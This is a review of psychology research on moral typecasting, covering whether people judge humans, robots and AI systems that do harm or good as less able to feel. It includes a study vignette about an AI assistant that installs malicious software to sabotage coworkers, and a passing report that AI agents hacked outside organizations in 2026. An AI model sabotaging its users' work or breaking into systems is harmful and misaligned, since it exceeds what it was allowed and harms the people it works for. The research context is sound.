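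The ratings of Wysa are the closest test of how people see an AI that does good. Wysa was described as offering therapeutic techniques to help people with emotional difficulties, and participants rated it higher than Alexa or Siri on both moral agency and moral patiency. Typecasting predicts that a helper will seem less of a patient. But describing a product's purpose is a weak substitute for showing it do a good deed, and Wysa's on-screen appearance as a penguin may also have affected the ratings.

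The general-mind view also has trouble explaining how people judge wrongdoers. When Khamitov and colleagues described muggers, perceived mind and moral standing fell together, as the view predicts. But the view also predicts that someone seen as having less mind will be held less responsible, and people don't usually excuse a mugger because he seems thoughtless and cold. How much mind people see in someone may affect whether they think he can be held responsible at all, but how much they blame him also depends on what he did.

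## Whether the trade-off depends on how it is measured

The accounts above make different predictions about four kinds of case. The table's first three columns compare someone with an ordinary adult, and the last compares a more capable entity with a less capable one.

| Account | Someone who does good | Someone who does evil | A victim | A more capable entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typecasting | Feels less | Feels less | Feels more, earns less blame | Less of a patient on the broad reading, no prediction on the narrow one |
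| Dehumanization | No loss of mind or moral standing | Less mental agency and less moral standing | No prediction | More moral standing |
| General mind | No change, unless the deed suggests more mind | Less of a patient, if the deed suggests less mind | No change | More moral agency and more moral patiency |

The table has no row for critics who deny that morality reduces to one agent and one patient, because they doubt that any single pattern covers every kind of moral judgment and so don't offer a rival one.

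All three accounts can explain why wrongdoers would seem less of a patient, so they disagree more sharply about people who do good and about more capable entities. But researchers can still study the same case and get opposite answers, because "an inverse relation" between moral agency and moral patiency can mean any of three things:

- Across a chosen list of people or things, those that participants rate higher in moral agency also get lower ratings for moral patiency.
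- Learning that someone has done good or evil makes people see that person as less of a patient.
- When participants have to compare two people, they pick one as more of an agent and the other as more of a patient.

Any of these could be true while the other two are false.

### Who is on the list

The correlation between perceived moral agency and moral patiency depends on which entities people rate. In the 2025 ratings by Ladak and colleagues, the corporation had very high moral agency and moderate moral patiency, the animals had low to moderate agency and high patiency, and the river had very low agency and high patiency. Across these entities, people appear to trade one quality off against the other, but in the same participants' ratings of the household objects, the AIs and the humans, the two appear to rise together.

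Gray and Wegner avoided the largest differences of this kind in their study of 14 people stepping on glass, since all 14 were human. But they chose each person to represent an agent, a patient or neither, and chose nobody to represent both, such as a firefighter who suffers terrible burns in a rescue. Including a few people like that might have weakened the correlation considerably.

A correlation between average ratings can differ from the correlation in any individual's ratings, so they also calculated it separately for each participant. The average of these correlations was similar to the correlation between average ratings, so the typical participant did make the trade-off across these 14 people.

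### Which moral agency, which patiency

An experiment that changes one fact about a person doesn't depend on a list, but its result can still depend on the measure. In the study by Manoli and colleagues, the human assistant who installed malicious software seemed more likely to do bad things, less likely to do good things, and less of a moral patient than the one who installed ordinary software. A researcher who measured moral agency by the capacity for harm would report that moral patiency fell as moral agency rose, while one who measured it by the capacity for good would report that both fell.

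The glass study's measure counted extreme blame and extreme praise equally, so by that measure the assistant's wrongdoing would probably count as an increase in agency.

Perceived moral patiency depends on how it is measured too. In the glass study, Gray and Wegner also asked how easy it would be to take advantage of each person. The answers correlated at 0.69 with how much pain participants expected the person to feel. The two measures are therefore related but not interchangeable, and someone expected to feel little pain may still seem easy to take advantage of.

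### Asking which of two people feels more

Most of the 2009 evidence that a person's deeds affect how much he seems to feel comes from side-by-side comparisons. Participants marked a point between Michael and Jeffrey on a single scale, and never rated either man's pain separately. Gray and Wegner explain that in pretests some effects were harder to detect without a comparison, though they don't say which. They add that comparisons may have drawbacks, and that participants in studies like these can often guess what the experimenter expects.

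Comparisons may have worked better simply because they are more sensitive to small differences. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 can be another's 6, and this variation can hide a small difference between two groups. When each participant compares the two men directly, differences in how people use the scale mostly cancel out. In the replication project *Many Labs 2*, ratings of how much a cut hurt had a standard deviation of about 1.25 on a seven-point scale. With that much variation, a study would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a point. The 2009 studies had between about 30 and 100 participants each.

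But a comparison can also produce a trade-off that separate ratings would not. Suppose a participant thinks that scalding coffee hurts everyone badly and would rate both men's pain at 6 out of 7. When asked which man it hurts more, this participant may look for a difference, and the only one in the story is that Jeffrey led and Michael followed. The scale also runs from "definitely Michael" to "definitely Jeffrey", so it measures how sure participants are, not how big the difference is. Someone who is quite sure that Michael feels very slightly more pain could therefore answer close to "definitely Michael".

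A comparison also makes each score depend on the other. In *Mind Perception in HRI*, an extreme example from human-robot interaction, participants chose whether a friendly or a neutral style of robot behaviour better reflected each of 18 mental capacities, 11 of which concerned experience. A participant who chose the friendly style for three of the 11 automatically gave the neutral style eight. Even a participant who thought that neither robot could feel anything would have given out all 11 points.

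Gray and Wegner's scale at least had a midpoint. But when participants say Michael feels more pain, we can't tell whether leading made Jeffrey seem tougher or following made Michael seem more sensitive. Including a third man who took no part in the deed would let us tell these explanations apart.

Participants may also have divided their answers between the two characters, giving Jeffrey the praise and Michael the pain. The flight bookings are evidence against this, because participants there attributed more intention to Jeffrey but not more pain to Michael.

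The study with the imaginary drug Salinex had a similar constraint. Three tablets can't be shared equally between two people, so a participant who saw no difference between Mother Teresa and a radiology technician still had to give one of them more. This could make a very slight preference look substantial, but it can't explain why Mother Teresa tended to get more of the pain tablets, since indifferent participants would have given more to each about equally often.

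Four of the 2009 studies used separate ratings. They varied a character's age or disability, compared people who were already well known, or changed who was sitting in the next seat. None of the seven numbered studies included the most direct test of the theory, which would have been to vary what someone had done and then ask for a separate rating of how much that person could feel.

Later researchers have come closer to this test, with mixed results. The assistant who installed malicious software was rated lower in moral patiency on separate ratings, but the charitable John kept his moral standing. Moral standing, however, isn't the same as sensitivity to pain.

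### Total mind and the difference between its parts

The 45-degree rotation that Gray and Wegner proposed, with one axis for total mind and one for the difference between agency and experience, can also show where particular capacities fall. For pain, which had a loading of 0.89 on experience and 0.41 on agency in the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, the new loadings are

total mind: (0.89 + 0.41)/√2 ≈ 0.92

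difference: (0.41 − 0.89)/√2 ≈ −0.34.

The table gives the same calculation for six of the 18 capacities. A negative number in the last column means the capacity leans towards experience, and a positive number towards agency.

| Capacity | Experience | Agency | Total mind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.79 | −0.58 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 | −0.34 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
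| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Morality | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Consciousness and thought are almost purely measures of total mind. Pain and morality lean in opposite directions, as typecasting would suggest, but both also depend heavily on total mind.

We can estimate the correlation between two capacities across the 13 characters by multiplying their loadings on each axis and adding the results. The rotation affects how the correlation is split between the two axes, but not its sign. For pain and morality, total mind contributes 0.83 and the difference contributes −0.14, so the correlation is about 0.69. The characters who seemed better at telling right from wrong mostly seemed more capable of feeling pain too. Even hunger and self-control, which are furthest apart on the difference axis, have a positive correlation of about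 0.32.

An example with simple numbers shows how both patterns can occur together. Imagine six entities:

| Entity | Agency | Experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| F | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Across all six entities, agency and experience have a correlation of 0.71. But when two entities have the same combined score for agency and experience, the one with more agency always has less experience.

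That second pattern follows from arithmetic alone, whereas typecasting is the testable claim that learning about a deed changes the balance between the two qualities by lowering one of them.

Suppose people rate a man at 5 for agency and 5 for experience, then learn that he rescued some hostages. If his agency rating rises to 7 and his experience rating falls to 3, that is a trade-off. If his experience rating stays at 5 instead, there is no trade-off, because he seems to feel as much as before. But the difference between the two ratings grows in both cases, so subtracting one from the other would produce what looks like evidence for typecasting either way. Researchers therefore need to report the two ratings separately.

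The 2007 survey also used side-by-side comparisons, and Tzelios and colleagues warn that this format could have shaped its results. But Gray and colleagues asked about each capacity in a separate survey, and mostly different people answered each one, so few respondents could have balanced one capacity against another. When Tzelios and colleagues had 270 students rate each entity separately, their single dimension explained nearly as much of the variation as total mind had in 2007, so the two formats give fairly similar estimates of how much that dimension matters.

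Researchers disagree about whether the remaining variation counts as a second dimension, and the answer depends partly on how many capacities a study asks about. A common rule keeps a dimension only if it explains more variation than a single capacity would. In 2007, the second dimension explained as much variation as 1.46 of the 18 capacities. The same share of nine capacities, roughly the number that Tzelios and colleagues used, would equal only 0.73 capacities and fail the test. The number of capacities can't be the whole explanation, because Tzelios and colleagues tried nine methods of counting dimensions and most gave the same answer.

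### Agency as one over patiency

Varshney turns the trade-off into a formula, with A for agency and P for patiency:

A ∝ 1/P.

This means that A multiplied by P always gives the same number, so doubling one halves the other. The 2025 ratings of moral agency and moral patiency by Ladak and colleagues show that this can't be literally true across entities:

adult human: 94.28 × 95.39 ≈ 8,990

Roomba: 23.20 × 18.41 ≈ 430.

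The product of moral agency and moral patiency is about 21 times higher for the human than for the Roomba. If every product equaled the human's, the Roomba would need a moral patiency of about 388 on a scale that stops at 100. If every product equaled the Roomba's, the human's moral patiency would be 4.5, which is lower than the rock's.

Varshney defines A by intention and planning and P by the capacity to suffer, so mental agency and experience may be a fairer test. The gap is even wider on these measures. The product of the two is about 9,080 for the human and less than 200 for the Roomba.

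The formula also fails when P is zero, the value Varshney uses to explain why nobody thinks it wrong to damage a rock. A would then be 1/0, which is undefined. A also grows without limit as P approaches zero, so something that could barely feel would be an enormously powerful agent.

Another problem is that the letters change meaning. Varshney first defines A as the intentionality of the agent and P as the vulnerability of the patient, such as a robber and the person robbed, but typecasting is about both qualities in one individual. This matters because Varshney also gives a formula for how wrong an act seems:

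W = k(A × P × H)^α.

H is how much the act seems to have caused the harm, and k and α adjust for the type of act and the culture. If A × P were constant in the wrongness formula, wrongness would depend only on H and these adjustments, so breaking a window by accident would seem as wrong as breaking it on purpose. To avoid this, each individual needs their own values of A and P. The typecasting formula would then link the robber's A to the robber's P, while the wrongness formula would multiply the robber's A by the victim's P.

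The typecasting formula works better if each entity has its own constant that represents how much mind it seems to have overall. The constant would be large for a human and small for a Roomba, and learning about a deed would change the balance between A and P without changing their product. This is close to the rotation, but it uses multiplication instead of addition.

The ratings of Matthew and Chris, the two men who followed a mafia boss's orders, fit this version quite well. Multiplying moral agency by sensitivity to pain and pleasure gives 24.8 for Matthew and 23.7 for Chris. But adding them gives 10.08 and 9.82, which are just as close, so the data don't support Varshney's formula over a straight-line trade-off. The ratings also compare two different men, not one man before and after a deed.

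Varshney was restating the theory, not testing it, and explains the formula only by saying that people suppress one perception when they have the other. The formula is safer to read as shorthand for that claim.

### What has been replicated

FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists one replication of Gray and Wegner's 2009 paper in its online record and marks it as successful. That replication, *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 findings from psychology, including the finding from one of the 2009 paper's seven numbered studies, the one about the tray of glasses.

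The main test was whether participants held an adult more responsible than a young child for pushing the tray. *Many Labs 2* describes the younger character as a baby, although he was five in the 2009 study. The table gives the differences between adult and child as d, the difference in average ratings divided by the standard deviation.

| Judgment | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Adult more responsible | 0.80 | 0.95 |
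| Adult acted more intentionally | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Adult feels less pain | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The replication's 95 percent confidence interval for responsibility runs from 0.91 to 1.00, much narrower than the original's 0.31 to 1.29. The project's replications did not always succeed. It found no effect (d = 0.00) when it tested whether copying out a story about sabotaging a colleague makes cleaning products more appealing.

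But the difference in responsibility does not test the inverse relation, because it concerns only one of the two qualities in the trade-off. Participants would presumably hold an adult more responsible than a baby whether they thought the adult felt more pain, less pain or the same amount.

In the replication, people also saw the adult as less sensitive to pain than the child. This counts against the simplest general-mind view, on which an adult should seem at least as capable of pain as a child. But the replication kept the difference in age, so it can't show that seeing someone as more of a moral agent makes that person seem less sensitive.

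In 2020, Xiao was preparing a broader replication at the University of Hong Kong. *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect* described a plan to repeat three of the 2009 studies, in five parts, and add an extension. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and, if it accepts the plan, agrees to publish whatever they find. Xiao was still waiting for that acceptance, and the abstract had blanks for the sample size and results.

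Xiao's poster on the project, *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, criticized the 2009 studies for having too few participants, relying on single questions and not fully testing whether good and evil deeds have the same effect. The replication would have added other measures and the missing conditions, and covered groups as well as individuals.

The complaint about sample size is fair. Three of the most important results about pain (the polluting boss, the restaurant bill compared with the flights, and the planted cocaine) were only narrowly statistically significant. Even if those effects are exactly as large as Gray and Wegner reported, a repeat with the same number of participants would reach significance only a little more than half the time.

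The Hong Kong replication does not seem to have been published. In November 2026, FORRT still listed only *Many Labs 2*. The lack of a publication is not evidence against typecasting, because researchers can abandon a replication before collecting any data.

Xiao's plan to add other rating scales could have helped settle the problem with comparisons. Researchers could give all participants the story about the environmental protester, then ask half of them which man the coffee hurts more and the other half to rate each man's pain separately. If there were enough participants, and the first group clearly favored one man while the second gave both men identical ratings, this would suggest that the comparison itself produces the trade-off.

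## Whether an AI that does harm or good is thought to feel less

If typecasting applies to AI, people should think a robot feels less after it rescues or attacks someone. On the dehumanization view, they should think this only of a robot that attacks, and they should also think it has less mental agency.

Robots are good test cases because nobody thinks hardship has hardened a care robot, whereas participants in 2009 may have thought that exile had hardened the Dalai Lama. But people may doubt that a machine acts intentionally, and a robot that attacks someone may just look broken.

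### A care robot and a falling man

Aleksandra Swiderska of the University of Warsaw and Dennis Küster of the University of Bremen compared typecasting with dehumanization in three experiments, published as *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*. They also considered the popular idea that a robot proves it has a human-like mind when it decides to hurt a person. Research on anthropomorphism gives this some support, since people tend to see more mind in things that behave in unexpectedly human ways. People might therefore rate a robot as having more mind after it attacks someone.

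In the first experiment, 125 people read about robots that look after the elderly, then a story in which an old man trips while out walking and a robot either attacks him or fails to support him. Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 7 on seven capacities for experience, seven for mental agency and two for consciousness. Some versions also described the robot's internal states, but this made no significant difference.

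The attacking robot was rated lower on agency and consciousness than the one that failed to help, but not reliably lower on experience. The lower agency rating fits the dehumanization view, but both theories predict that the attacker will also seem to feel less, and the ratings did not clearly show this.

Participants tended to see the attack as unintentional, rating it 2.86 on a scale where 7 meant "definitely intentional", compared with 2.40 for the failure to help. Many may have imagined a malfunction. The agency questions were about controlling actions and telling right from wrong, and people could reasonably rate a malfunctioning machine low on both without wanting to dehumanize it.

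Short animations made the intention much clearer. The 129 participants watched either a robot or a human approach an old man. The agent either kicked him in the back, making him fall, or ran towards him as he started to fall and knelt beside him. Participants rated the kick as highly intentional (6.30) and the attempt to help as less so (4.52).

The attackers scored lower than the helpers on agency, consciousness and experience. The published statistics imply a gap of about one point for agency and 0.6 for experience. The gap did not differ detectably between robots and humans, but with only about 32 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Overall, participants thought the robots felt much less than the humans (2.91 against 5.32) but rated the robots' agency almost as high (4.35 against 4.50).

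This result counts against the idea that good and evil deeds have the same effect on how much an agent seems to feel. It doesn't show whether the kick lowered the ratings or the attempt to help raised them, because nobody saw a robot that did neither. Both deeds may also have made the robot seem less sensitive, with the kick doing so more, which would fit a weaker form of typecasting.

General disapproval may also have lowered the attackers' ratings. Participants reported feeling more uneasy about the attacking robot than the helping one (4.18 against 2.84), and the difference was larger for humans (4.87 against 2.47). (The paper prints these figures with the results of another experiment, but only the animations included human agents.)

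Swiderska and Küster also asked how much the old man suffered. Participants thought he suffered somewhat less when he appeared with a robot (5.68) than with a human (6.09). The researchers suggest that harm seems less serious when a lesser mind inflicts it. But these averages combine the kicks with the attempts to help, so they don't show that people think a robot's kick hurts less. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) made the robot the victim instead.

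### A gain from kindness

The remaining experiment, which used still images, is the most informative about feeling because it included a robot that did nothing. Each of 112 people saw one picture of a robot and an old man about to fall. The robot was attacking him with a club, stretching out its arms towards him, or showing no intention.

The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. For rightness, 1 is extremely wrong and 7 is extremely right. The third column shows how far the average rightness rating is from the neutral midpoint of 4. Gray and Wegner used the same kind of measure for moral agency in their study of people stepping on glass.

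| Robot | Rightness of the act | Distance from neutral | Intention | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent | 2.08 | 1.92 | 5.89 | 2.67 |
| Benevolent | 5.21 | 1.21 | 4.71 | 3.39 |
| Unresponsive | 3.59 | 0.41 | 4.92 | 2.42 |

Participants thought the benevolent robot felt the most and the unresponsive robot the least, a difference of almost one point. If typecasting were right, they should have thought the unresponsive robot felt the most, since its act was closest to neutral.

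The results don't support the dehumanization view either. It predicts that people will see less feeling in the malevolent robot than in the unresponsive one, but the malevolent robot's average was slightly higher. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 points below the unresponsive robot to 0.9 above it. Cruelty could therefore have slightly reduced how much feeling people saw in the robot, but probably by less than kindness increased it.

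Swiderska and Küster conclude that people saw less mind in malevolent robots than in benevolent or neutral ones. The difference between malevolent and neutral robots holds for agency in the first experiment, if a robot that fails to help counts as neutral, but it doesn't hold for experience in the images. A better summary of the images is that people saw more feeling in a robot that tried to help.

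The gain has other possible explanations. Swiderska and Küster note that the benevolent robot's face may have looked afraid for the falling man, and fear was one of the seven capacities in the experience score. The unresponsive robot is also a doubtful comparison, since a carer that stands by while an old man falls may seem callous. A robot folding laundry in an empty room would have been a better baseline. The evidence for any effect is fairly weak, because the joint test of experience, agency and consciousness narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

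Ratings of agency didn't differ significantly between the three robots in the images. But the malevolent robot scored highest on a separate scale of traits such as willful, potent and energetic (4.87, against 4.13 and 4.05 for the others). Khamitov and colleagues used the same scale to measure agency in people. Swiderska and Küster attribute the high score to the club. However, *Moral Behaviour Alters Impressions of Humans and Ais on Teams* (Shank, Dew and Sajjad, 2024), a study of cheating, also found that unethical AIs seemed more powerful. People may see a harmful AI as forceful without thinking that it plans well or understands what it is doing.

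A drop in perceived feeling is also hard to detect when ratings start low. The unresponsive robot's rating of 2.42 is already close to the bottom of a scale that starts at 1, and the real AI systems in the survey by Ladak and colleagues also got very low ratings for experience. An AI's cruelty can't lower such ratings much, whereas its kindness could raise them much further. To test for a drop, researchers would need an AI that participants already believe can feel.

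A much larger experiment supports the idea that kindness helps. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, 1,163 people judged descriptions of AIs that varied in 11 features. Each feature made harming the AI seem more wrong, and a human-like body and prosociality had the largest effects. But prosociality included expressing and recognizing emotions as well as cooperating and making moral judgments. People may think it is more wrong to harm an AI that expresses emotion because it seems to feel, whether or not it does anything good. The experiment also measured how wrong people thought it was to harm an AI, which they can judge without deciding whether it feels pain.

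### An assistant that sabotages the office

Manoli and colleagues ran two larger, preregistered experiments with their story of the office assistant who installs malicious software. The assistant was either an AI or a human. The assistant does this when the department has an important deadline, and many coworkers get scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, everyone carries on working.

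The first experiment had 720 participants and described the AI as a chatbot. The second had 684 and called the assistant Ezal, a name that people in a pilot study had found neither very human nor very machine-like. Participants rated how likely the assistant was to do bad things (negative moral agency) and good things (positive moral agency). They also rated its moral patiency by how much they agreed with six statements, such as that it deserves respectful treatment.

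The table gives the averages from the second experiment, on scales from 1 to 7. In each cell, the first number comes from participants who read the neutral version and the second from those who read about the sabotage.

| Who participants rated | Negative moral agency | Positive moral agency | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38, 5.17 | 4.71, 3.16 | 4.89, 3.64 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70, 5.58 | 4.97, 2.70 | 6.45, 4.76 |
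| AIs in general | 2.51, 3.61 | 4.95, 4.73 | 4.28, 3.65 |
| Humans in general | 4.05, 4.15 | 4.44, 4.50 | 6.59, 6.34 |

The sabotage lowered the AI's average moral patiency rating by 1.25 points and the human's by 1.69, although the paper's discussion reports a larger drop for the AI. The human's rating started higher, and as a share of the distance from the starting rating to the bottom of the scale, the drops were almost identical, at 32 percent for the AI and 31 percent for the human.

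In the first experiment, the sabotage also lowered the moral patiency of both assistants, and Manoli and colleagues report a larger drop for the human. The deed accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in these ratings, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors, compared with 24 percent in the second experiment. (The averages printed for the individual chatbot go the wrong way, and most of the figures match those for assistants in general, so they are probably a misprint.)

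These large effects show that an AI can lose moral standing through what it does, but not that people thought it felt less. Someone can think that a saboteur deserves less respect and still believe that it feels as much as before. The difference between moral standing and feeling may explain why the rating of Ezal, the AI, had so much room to fall. It started above the middle of the patiency scale, and robots rarely start that high when people rate their capacity to feel.

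The experiments also don't favor typecasting over dehumanization, since both predict that a wrongdoer will seem less of a patient. In Manoli and colleagues' stories, the assistant never does anything especially good, such as staying late to rescue a colleague's work. They acknowledge this omission and that AI actions can be morally positive.

The story also gives the AI an oddly human motive. An office worker might break a computer to hide that he is behind, but a chatbot has little reason to want an excuse. About 18 percent of the people recruited failed a comprehension check, which included whether the assistant was an AI. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with stories in which AIs behave like humans. Those who passed may still have pictured the assistant as more like a lazy employee than software.

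### Blaming all AIs for one

The same experiments tested what Manoli and colleagues call moral spillover, in which people's attitudes to one individual carry over to others of its kind. After Ezal the AI committed sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were more likely to do bad things and deserved less moral concern. Their ratings of the moral patiency of AIs in general fell by 0.63 points, about half as much as their ratings of Ezal. When Ezal was a human, ratings of humans in general fell by only 0.25 points, about 15 percent of the drop for Ezal.

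Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They found no significant spillover to humans in general on any of the three measures. This conclusion may be too strong for moral patiency. Ratings of humans varied much less than ratings of AIs, and judging by the printed standard errors, a test using only the ratings of humans would probably detect their drop of 0.25. If so, the spillover on moral patiency would differ between AIs and humans only in degree.

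It also depends on which groups participants compare. In the first experiment, they judged either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general, and perceived moral patiency fell by almost the same amount for both, from 3.82 to 3.45 for the chatbots and from 5.89 to 5.53 for the humans. People apparently thought worse of personal assistants in general after one was dishonest, but hardly changed their view of humanity because of one dishonest human.

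The researchers could also check whether the story had simply put people in a bad mood, because everyone in the second experiment rated both AIs and humans in general, whichever kind of assistant they had read about. The results held up when the analysis took both sets of ratings into account.

Typecasting doesn't explain why the other AIs lost standing, because they hadn't done anything. For it to do so, the role would have to carry over from the AI that acted to AIs as a category, much as some researchers think people cast men as perpetrators. Manoli and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that people see AIs as much alike and know too few of them to have settled views.

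Research on ordinary mistakes has found a similar pattern. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments on AI in government welfare programs, with over 3,000 participants, in which people generalized more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one human's failure to other humans. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from four experiments on different settings. The researchers attribute it to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors.

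Some of this generalizing is sensible. Thousands of assistants may run on the same model, so a fault in one is evidence about the others, whereas one employee's dishonesty is almost no evidence of a stranger's. A fault in one assistant is therefore a good reason to trust other copies less, but a weaker reason to think that AIs in general deserve less respect, since many of them are unrelated to the one that misbehaved.

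### Tests with current systems

Swiderska and Küster published their experiments in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and their robots existed only in stories, pictures and animations. Many people now talk to AI every day. The sabotage story is also more plausible now. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organizations in 2026.

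Recent studies use more realistic systems, but they cover only parts of the question. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data. Thirty-six percent put some blame on the AI system. When the researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, these participants often moved some of its share to the victim or the AI's user.

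A substantial minority of people therefore treat a chatbot as something that can be at fault, which typecasting requires. At the end of the study, participants also rated the agency and experience of the AI systems they use every day, so that the researchers could compare these ratings with blame. But a link would not show that causing harm makes an AI seem less able to feel, because participants rated different systems from the ones in the cases.

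*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports an experiment in the opposite direction, varying how much mind an AI seemed to have and measuring blame. Among about 100 participants, those who read the description suggesting more mind rated the AI higher on agency (3.50 against 2.76) and experience (2.21 against 1.23). They also held the AI somewhat more responsible for the harm and the company less responsible. Perceived feeling and blame rose together, as the general-mind view predicts, though the rise in blame only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. Because perceived agency also rose, the extra blame may have had nothing to do with feeling.

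The closest thing to a test with a live chatbot is an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, described in Dolan (2026), *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. In China, 447 people chatted about stress for around six minutes with a specially built chatbot whose tone was either warm or formal and efficient. They then read a moral dilemma, and the chatbot recommended either harming one person to save more people or refusing to cause harm.

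Participants attributed slightly more moral emotion, such as sympathy and concern, to the chatbot that accepted the harm. Zhang suggests that they saw its answer as showing concern for saving lives. When lives were at stake, participants also attributed both more moral agency and more moral emotion to the formal chatbot, particularly if it accepted the trade-off. Moral typecasting predicts instead that an AI that seems more of a moral agent will seem to feel less.

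But the questions about moral emotion included simulated concern, and a chatbot can seem concerned about others without seeming able to suffer. The chatbot also only gave advice and never harmed or rescued anyone itself. A user who thinks a chatbot cares about the people in a dilemma may still see nothing wrong with insulting it or switching it off.

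## Whether being harmed makes an entity seem less of an agent

Moral typecasting also implies that seeing someone as a patient makes him seem less of an agent. The theory predicts that once people know someone has been robbed or beaten, they will see him as less able to do good or evil, and so blame or praise him less for what he does next. It predicts the same for a robot that people have kicked.

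In a 2009 study, participants blamed a car thief slightly less if he was sensitive to pain, but nobody had hurt him. If people learned that someone had, they might see him as more able to feel and as less of an agent. Typecasting and dyadic completion both predict the first change, but only typecasting predicts the second. An experiment that finds people see more feeling in a victim therefore doesn't show that they also see less agency.

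### Respect for a robot

Jaime Banks of Syracuse University and two colleagues looked for the trade-off in an online experiment. Participants watched videos of humans treating a robot either morally or immorally, in scenarios covering care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity and liberty. *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024) reports that participants who thought the robot more capable of right and wrong also tended to think it deserved more moral consideration. This positive correlation between perceived moral agency and perceived moral patiency held in both the moral and the immoral scenarios, and across the six domains.

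This counts against a simple trade-off, but the correlation compares participants with each other. Someone who thinks of robots as rather like people will rate any robot high on both, so the correlation doesn't show whether the mistreatment changed anyone's opinion of what the robot could do.

The result may also depend on what counts as moral patiency. Banks and a colleague developed a scale to measure it in robots. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* lists the scale's 18 statements, three for each of the six domains, which all begin "This robot should". The table gives one statement from each domain.

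| Domain | This robot should ... |
|---|---|
| Care | have its opinions considered |
| Fairness | be treated as an equal |
| Authority | be obeyed |
| Loyalty | have a devoted protector |
| Purity | be protected from violent or lewd media |
| Liberty | be freed from control by others |

None of the 18 statements mentions pain, feeling or physical damage. The closest are a few about protection. Nearly half make sense only for something that can think or act for itself, including the statements that people should help the robot achieve its goals or admire its skills. A baby, the standard example of a moral patient, would score low on this scale because people don't generally think babies should be obeyed.

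A positive link with moral agency is therefore partly a product of the measures. Banks counts a robot's ability to make moral decisions independently of its creators as part of its moral agency. A person who sees a robot as independent in this way has a reason to agree that it should be free from control, whether or not they think it can suffer. To the extent that the experiment relied on statements like these, it shows that people who see a robot as more of an agent want to give it more respect, but not whether they think it can be helped or harmed, which is what typecasting is about.

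The scale's breadth has some justification. For *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021), Banks asked 442 Americans to describe how people might treat robots well or badly. Their answers ranged from damaging a robot's body to affirming that it is a person and even worshipping it as a god. For many, treating a robot well seems to have meant treating it like a human being.

In later studies, Banks asked about pain, and the results suggest that the respect items aren't the whole explanation. In the first, 422 Americans watched a video in which a human-sized robot called Ray introduced itself. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Ray has a mind, is capable of morality, can experience pain and is trustworthy. Every pair of ratings was positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.17 to 0.51.

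Before the video, each participant read a message affirming or denying one of four qualities: mind, moral agency, moral patiency or trustworthiness. Ratings tended to be higher after an affirmation than after a denial, whichever quality the message was about. If people saw moral patients as less capable of moral agency, a message that Ray is a moral patient should have lowered its rating for morality. Each rating changed most in response to the message about that quality, but this overall pattern doesn't show how the message about patiency affected the rating for morality.

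In the second study, with 400 people, the correlation coefficients ranged from 0.24 to 0.62 for Ray and from 0.35 to 0.73 for a woman who introduced herself in nearly the same words. Presumably almost no one doubted that the woman feels pain. Some of the correlation probably comes from people who give high ratings to everything, which would also affect the ratings of Ray.

The pattern did not hold when 42 students met either Ray or the woman in person. No two of Ray's four ratings were significantly correlated, but only about 20 students met the robot, so a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.4 to be significant. Banks noticed that many of these students rated Ray very low for pain but high for mind or morality. These ratings fit typecasting but may have another cause, since people have generally rated robots as better at planning than at feeling, even when nobody has done anything to the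 robots.

### A patient, a robot and a corpse

To isolate the effect of harm, *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) compared harmed and unharmed entities that seem to have little or no mind. In one story, a nurse either does her job or deliberately unplugs the food supply of a patient in a vegetative state (Association for Psychological Science, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*). In the others, a caretaker stabs a robot and a mortician violates a corpse (Live Science, *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*). Participants attributed more mind to the patient, the robot and the corpse when someone deliberately harmed them.

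Dyadic completion predicts that people will see more feeling in a victim. But Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* that the victims gained both agency and experience, rather than gaining one at the expense of the other. The patient in a vegetative state and the corpse had almost no agency to lose, so their agency ratings could hardly fall. Participants may also have reasoned that a patient who can feel pain must be awake enough to think.

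A fifth experiment used fully conscious victims, and here deliberate harm reduced how much mind people saw in them. Ward and colleagues connect this with dehumanization. Typecasting could explain the result only if the victims lost agency while keeping or gaining experience. Küster and Swiderska point out that Ward and colleagues included agency in an overall score for mind, and a fall in such a score could come from either agency or experience.

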